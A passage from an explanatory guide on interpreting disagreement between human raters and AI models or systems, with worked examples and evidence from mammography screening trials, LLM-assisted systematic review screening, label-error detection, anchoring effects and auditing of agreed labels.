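Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to sort disagreements using repeated labels alone. If people disagree with one another but each is consistent, the item would count as subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it would count as ambiguous or difficult, or the labels as poor. To test this, two researchers read the items and classed them as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their classes had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The test was weak, because the two researchers hardly agreed on the classes themselves, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Still, it gives little reason to think that repetition alone can tell ambiguity from error, so a practical procedure also needs the raters' reasons:

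1. Repeat the rating without showing anyone the earlier labels. Run each model several times, and give people about two weeks. If the raters' most common labels now match, treat the original disagreement as noise.
2. For models, swap the order of the answers and reword the prompt. If the label follows the change, treat it as noise and average over the different versions.
3. Compare how often each rater uses each label on the same set of items. If one rater is generally stricter, agree on a standard and adjust the labels or scores before looking at single items.
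4. For the disagreements that remain, collect a reason for each label and have every rater judge all the reasons without names. Check factual claims against an outside source and interpretations against the coding rule. A label is an error if its reason fails this check, and probably an error if its author withdraws it.
5. If more than one label survives, treat the item as ambiguous. Record the surviving labels, or rewrite the question or rule so that only one fits.

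A few repeats can miss instability. If a judge says yes to an item 80% of the time, three runs will all give the same label 52% of the time, and ten runs will do so 11% of the time. Three runs are enough to find the most unstable items, but checking whether one important verdict is stable takes more.

A label can stay consistent through the first two steps and still be wrong, because a rater may repeat the same mistake under every wording. Only the fourth step can catch this, but it takes the most work. Doing the easier steps first leaves fewer items for people to discuss. Including some undisputed items in the fourth step is also useful, because raters who share a misconception will never disagree about it.

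## Disagreement between a model and a human reviewer in practice

Asking every rater for reasons takes too long when a team has thousands of items. A common shortcut is to have a model and a person rate each item separately, accept the labels they agree on, and send the disputed items to an arbiter for a third look.

Suppose a person and a model label 10,000 items yes or no. The person is wrong on 5% of them and the model on 10%. The formula for two raters gives these counts:

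| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed items | 1,400 | 1,008 |
| Human errors among the disputed items | 450 | 254 |
| Human errors that pass unseen | 50 | 246 |
| Error rate among agreed items | 0.6% | 2.7% |

When the person and the model tend to make the same errors, they agree more often and the arbiter has 28% less work, but almost five times as many errors go undetected. A falling dispute rate can therefore mean that review is getting worse. A model that makes the same mistakes as people could pass the alternative annotator test and still be a poor second rater.

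The arrangement also depends on the arbiter. If the model and the person err independently, the person is right on 950 of the 1,400 disputed items, so an arbiter who always sided with the person would be right 68% of the time but would correct none of the person's errors.

### Mammograms read by a person and an AI system

Breast screening provides the best field evidence, because in Swedish and British programmes two people already read each mammogram and arbiters decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, and others arbitrate every case that either reader flags.

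*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial called ScreenTrustCAD at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the AI system's score and markings. This design let the researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women.

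| Readers | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 | 269 |

The counts of cases discussed include those that both readers flagged, so the readers disagreed less often than the counts suggest. Replacing one radiologist with AI led to 21% more discussions but 4% fewer recalls and 4% more cancers detected. The trial could not measure how many cancers all three readers missed, because only women with a positive reading had further tests.

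*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that used AI as an extra check after two people had read each mammogram and settled any dispute. Reviewers saw the AI's opinion only if it favoured recall and the human decision did not. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women (12%). The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by routine reading. That is about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer, though 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Some of the other 1,290 flags may also have been correct, since the researchers did not yet have the three years of follow-up that would reveal missed cancers.

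*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had long follow-up because it used old mammograms. It compared the original pair of human readers with the first reader plus an AI system, for 45,602 women at two London centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made new arbitration decisions on 8,732 cases. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, using AI raised the dispute rate from 3.9% to 9.4%. It still reduced total reading time by an estimated 36%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

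Over 39 months, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. Some cancers were found at the original screening, some through symptoms before the next screening (interval cancers), and others at the next screening three years later. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| | Two people | One person and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither reader flagged the cancer | 320 | 250 |
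| A reader flagged it, but arbiters dismissed it | 56 | 117 |
| Arbiters recalled the woman, or both readers did | 347 | 356 |

The pair with AI flagged 70 more cancers than the human pair, but after arbitration the gain was only nine, which was not statistically significant. A simulation without real arbiters would not show this drop. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI system on old mammograms from five British services and estimated that using it as second reader would raise cancer detection by 18–20%.

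The 250 cancers that neither the person nor the AI system flagged are errors that checking for disagreement would not find. All but about three were interval or next-round cancers, and some were probably not visible at the original screening. Agreement was still informative, since about 0.6% of the women whom both readers passed were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with about 8% of those whom at least one reader flagged.

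The AI system and human readers also missed many of the same cancers in a much larger set of mammograms. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* includes 1,812 interval cancers, which by definition human screening had not caught. When the AI system was set to pass the 90% of examinations with the lowest scores, it passed 62% of these cancers.

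AI systems and human readers seem to miss different cancers, which makes their disagreements useful. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or human readers caught, but not both. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed.

AI can also improve screening without acting as a separate reader. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and supported their reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*. This is good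 evidence for AI in screening, but the trial did not test whether disagreement between AI and radiologists is a sign of uncertainty. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women.

### Models as second screeners in systematic reviews

Researchers doing a systematic review try to find every study on a question, so they may have to screen thousands of titles and abstracts. Wrongly excluding a study is usually worse than wrongly including one, because someone will later read the included studies in full.

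*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) trained a model to screen studies for one review. If the model had screened first, people would have read only 13.6% of the ineligible studies, but they would never have seen 8.8% of the eligible ones. The paper therefore suggests using the model as a second or third screener, after at least one person has screened everything. The eligible studies that the model rejected would then show up as disagreements with a human screener.

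The number of disputes could still be large. If 200 of 10,000 records were eligible, these rates would give about 1,335 records that the person excluded and the model included, and 18 that the person included and the model excluded. A second screener is mainly there to find studies that the person wrongly excluded, and any that the model caught would be among the 1,335. But if a comparison treats human decisions as correct, all 1,335 count as the model's mistakes. Such a comparison can't show how often the model was right in a dispute, or which eligible studies both rejected.

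Some teams let two models do the first screening. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used one model from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. Neither had access to the other's decisions, and their disagreements went to a person. This saves more human time, but an eligible study is lost if both models reject it and nobody checks. The models also couldn't screen 602 of the 1,484 records in the usual way because those records had no abstract. Similarly, in breast screening, Warren and colleagues had to leave out 8.7% of women because their images were outside the AI system's limits.

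*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) argues that researchers need to know where and why models and people disagree, not just how often. Dispute rates alone are a poor basis for choosing a second screener, for the same reason as in the example of 10,000 items.

### Finding wrong reference labels

Disagreement can also expose mistakes in existing datasets. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to relabel test data from the TRUE benchmark. The models' labels differed from up to about 40% of a dataset's original labels, which would normally count as poor performance. Experts then relabelled disputed examples and found a considerable number of errors in the original labels of every dataset. In one case, the original label was 0, the model gave a probability of 0.98 that it should be 1, and the experts also chose 1.

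This method gives a minimum for the number of wrong labels. If a model disputes 20% of labels, and experts check a random sample of those and find 30% wrong, then at least 6% of all the labels are wrong. The undisputed labels, which the experts didn't check, may also contain errors.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels attributes of speakers in several languages. An expert reviewed a subset of its items, chosen mainly because people and a model disagreed on them. The annotators, who worked through more than 10,000 items, had missed some fairly obvious cases. For example, they missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, which the model had labelled correctly. A model is well suited to catching such omissions as a second rater, because tiredness is unlikely to make both it and a person overlook the same sentence.

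Correcting only disputed labels makes the model look better than it is. In the example with correlated errors, suppose experts correct every disputed label. The 246 items that both the person and the model labeled wrong keep their wrong labels, so the model's wrong answers on them count as correct. Its measured accuracy would be 92.5%, although its true accuracy is 90%. A team evaluating the same model on the corrected data should therefore check some undisputed labels too.

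### Arbiters who favour one side

In the Stockholm trial, arbiters seem to have trusted radiologists more than AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports an analysis that grouped 54,991 women in the trial by who or what had flagged them.

| Who flagged the case | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
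| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The last column is the product of the other two. In each of the first two rows, only one of the three readers had flagged the case, so the vote was two to one against recall. Arbiters recalled about three times the share of women when the lone flag came from a radiologist, although AI-only flags led to twice as many cancers being found. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had found nothing suspicious made arbiters more likely to dismiss AI-only flags.

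The arbiters presumably recalled the most suspicious of the cases that only the AI system had flagged, and the others may include few cancers, so these figures don't prove that the arbiters should have recalled many more women. Warren and colleagues provide better evidence because they knew the outcomes. Their arbiters overruled the AI system on 93 women with cancer, but also on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93, and in 36 of these the AI system had marked the wrong place. It had marked only the cancer in 24. Many of the dismissals were therefore understandable, and the extra marks may have put off some arbiters.

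Disagreement between readers can remain informative after arbiters have settled it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that, among pairs of human readers, 23% of the cancers found at screening had been flagged by only one of the two. Women whom one reader had flagged but arbiters had cleared also had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. A programme could keep a record of these women and look at their next mammograms more carefully.

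### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

People tend to favour an answer they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. The annotator of the store worker's comment changed labels after reading what the models had written. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring when crowd workers labelled deliberately ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model. The paper notes that crowd workers may be unusually easy to sway and that experts might be more resistant.

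Even moderate anchoring can make disagreement useless as a sign of uncertainty. In the example with independent errors, half of the disagreements would disappear if the person saw the model's label first and adopted it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

| | Separate ratings | Model's label shown first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed items | 1,400 | 700 |
| Human errors in total | 500 | 750 |
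| Human errors that pass unseen | 50 | 525 |

The person adopts 225 correct labels but also 475 wrong ones. Agreement rises from 86% to 93%, while the number of errors that nobody will review rises tenfold.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. The marks came from either an AI system or another radiologist, chosen at random, and the reviewers knew which in only half of the cases. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from AI than if it came from a radiologist. Telling them the source of the marks raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the extra suspicion also led them to dismiss 13 correct marks by the AI system.

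Even these sceptical reviewers repeated many of the first reader's mistakes. They missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, but in only 13 of 316 where the first reader had marked it. They also kept 201 of the first reader's 394 false alarms, but raised new ones in only 55 of the 998 healthy breasts that the first reader had passed. Some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so part of this pattern would occur even if the first reader's marks had no influence. The study can't separate the two causes because none of its reviewers worked without the marks.

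The simplest way to keep the model's label from influencing the person's is to record the person's label before showing the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* and the Aberdeen study did. In four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second human reader could see the first reader's opinion. This may not matter much, since among the three services that arbitrate only disagreements, the one with blind reading arbitrated 3.4% of cases and the other two arbitrated 2.7% and 3.9%.

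### Rare positives and shared training

When the label that matters is rare, the overall dispute rate barely reflects how often both raters miss it. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 items are true yes items, and the person and the model each miss 20 of them but make no other mistakes. If their misses are independent, they miss four of the same items and dispute 32. If they miss the same 20, they dispute none, so there are five times as many unseen misses, but the dispute rate is only 0.3 percentage points lower. Kappa would rise from 0.80 to 1, wrongly suggesting that the review had improved.

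Rare positives also make arbitration harder. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 93% of arbitrated cases were negative. A reviewer who correctly dismisses nine cases out of ten may start to dismiss the tenth too quickly. In Aberdeen, reviewers recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds, and 31% of those whose cases took two to five minutes. Suspicious cases take longer to review, so this doesn't show that haste caused any misses. Those quick reviews did find three of the 11 cancers, though.

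Training a model on the reviewers' labels can also remove useful disagreement. If a review team wrongly excludes every study with a small sample, a model trained on its decisions will probably learn to do the same. It will then agree with the team on the studies that need a second look. Reidsma and Carletta's simulated classifiers learned their coders' habits in this way. A model trained on labels from another source, such as biopsy results or a different team, may learn to catch what the reviewers miss.

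### Auditing agreed items

A team can't learn how many errors agreement hides by studying disputes alone. It also needs to check a random sample of agreed items. In the example with correlated errors, suppose auditors check 200 of the 1,008 disputed items and 500 of the 8,992 agreed ones. They find that the person was wrong on 50 of the first group (25%) and 14 of the second (2.8%). Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives:

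estimated human errors = 1,008 × 0.25 + 8,992 × 0.028 = 252 + 252 = 504

Half of the person's errors are therefore among the items that would have passed without review. The estimated error rate for agreed items is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 4.6%, or roughly 150 to 420 errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 500 would be reassuring but still compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%.

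The auditors should not know which items were disputed, since they might look less carefully at items the raters had agreed on. They also need better evidence than the raters had, such as more time, outside records or later outcomes, or they may repeat a mistake the raters shared. Screening programmes, for example, can't biopsy thousands of apparently healthy women, so they have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

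If positives are rare, a simple random sample of the items on which the model and reviewer agreed will contain very few. It is more efficient to check a larger share of the agreed items that the model scored as most suspicious, then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

The audit also helps to decide which items deserve a third look. Let *p* be the probability that an item's label is wrong, *r* the chance that the arbiter would correct it, *L* the cost of leaving the error and *c* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if:

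*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

If an uncorrected error is as bad as having to do 100 reviews, and arbiters correct 90% of errors, an item is worth reviewing when *p* is above 1/(0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. If the model and the human reviewer make errors independently, 0.6% of the items they agree on are wrong, so those items can skip review. If their errors are correlated, the rate is 2.7%, and all of those items would be worth reviewing. The rule ignores the possibility that an arbiter changes a correct label by mistake, which can matter when nearly all labels are right. Missed cases and false alarms usually do different amounts of harm, so they need separate thresholds.

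If the model gives a score, the team can use it to treat items differently even when the model and the reviewer agree on them. The million mammograms show that the benefit of extra review can fall quickly. The table is based on the assumption that the AI system flags the examinations with the highest scores.

| Share of examinations flagged | Interval cancers among them | Extra interval cancers per 1,000 extra examinations |
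| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 696 (38%) | 6.8 |
| 20% | 974 (54%) | 2.7 |
| 30% | 1,187 (66%) | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1,470 (81%) | 1.4 |

The last column corresponds to *p* for each additional group of examinations. The chance that arbiters act on a flag, *r*, may be low for these cancers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the pair with AI flagged 32% of interval cancers, but only 9% led to recall. In Aberdeen, a stricter threshold would have added 4% to the reading workload instead of 6%, but missed one of the 11 extra cancers.

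A threshold that suits old data may not suit new data. Kelly and colleagues set an AI system's threshold using mammograms from 2016, then ran the system at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting patients' care. It flagged 11–12% of women, more than twice as many as the first human readers did. After about two weeks, the researchers set a stricter threshold, which lowered the rates to 6.7% at one of the two services and 10% at the other. In the 2016 data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model but 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. A team should therefore repeat its audit whenever the equipment, the instructions or the model changes.
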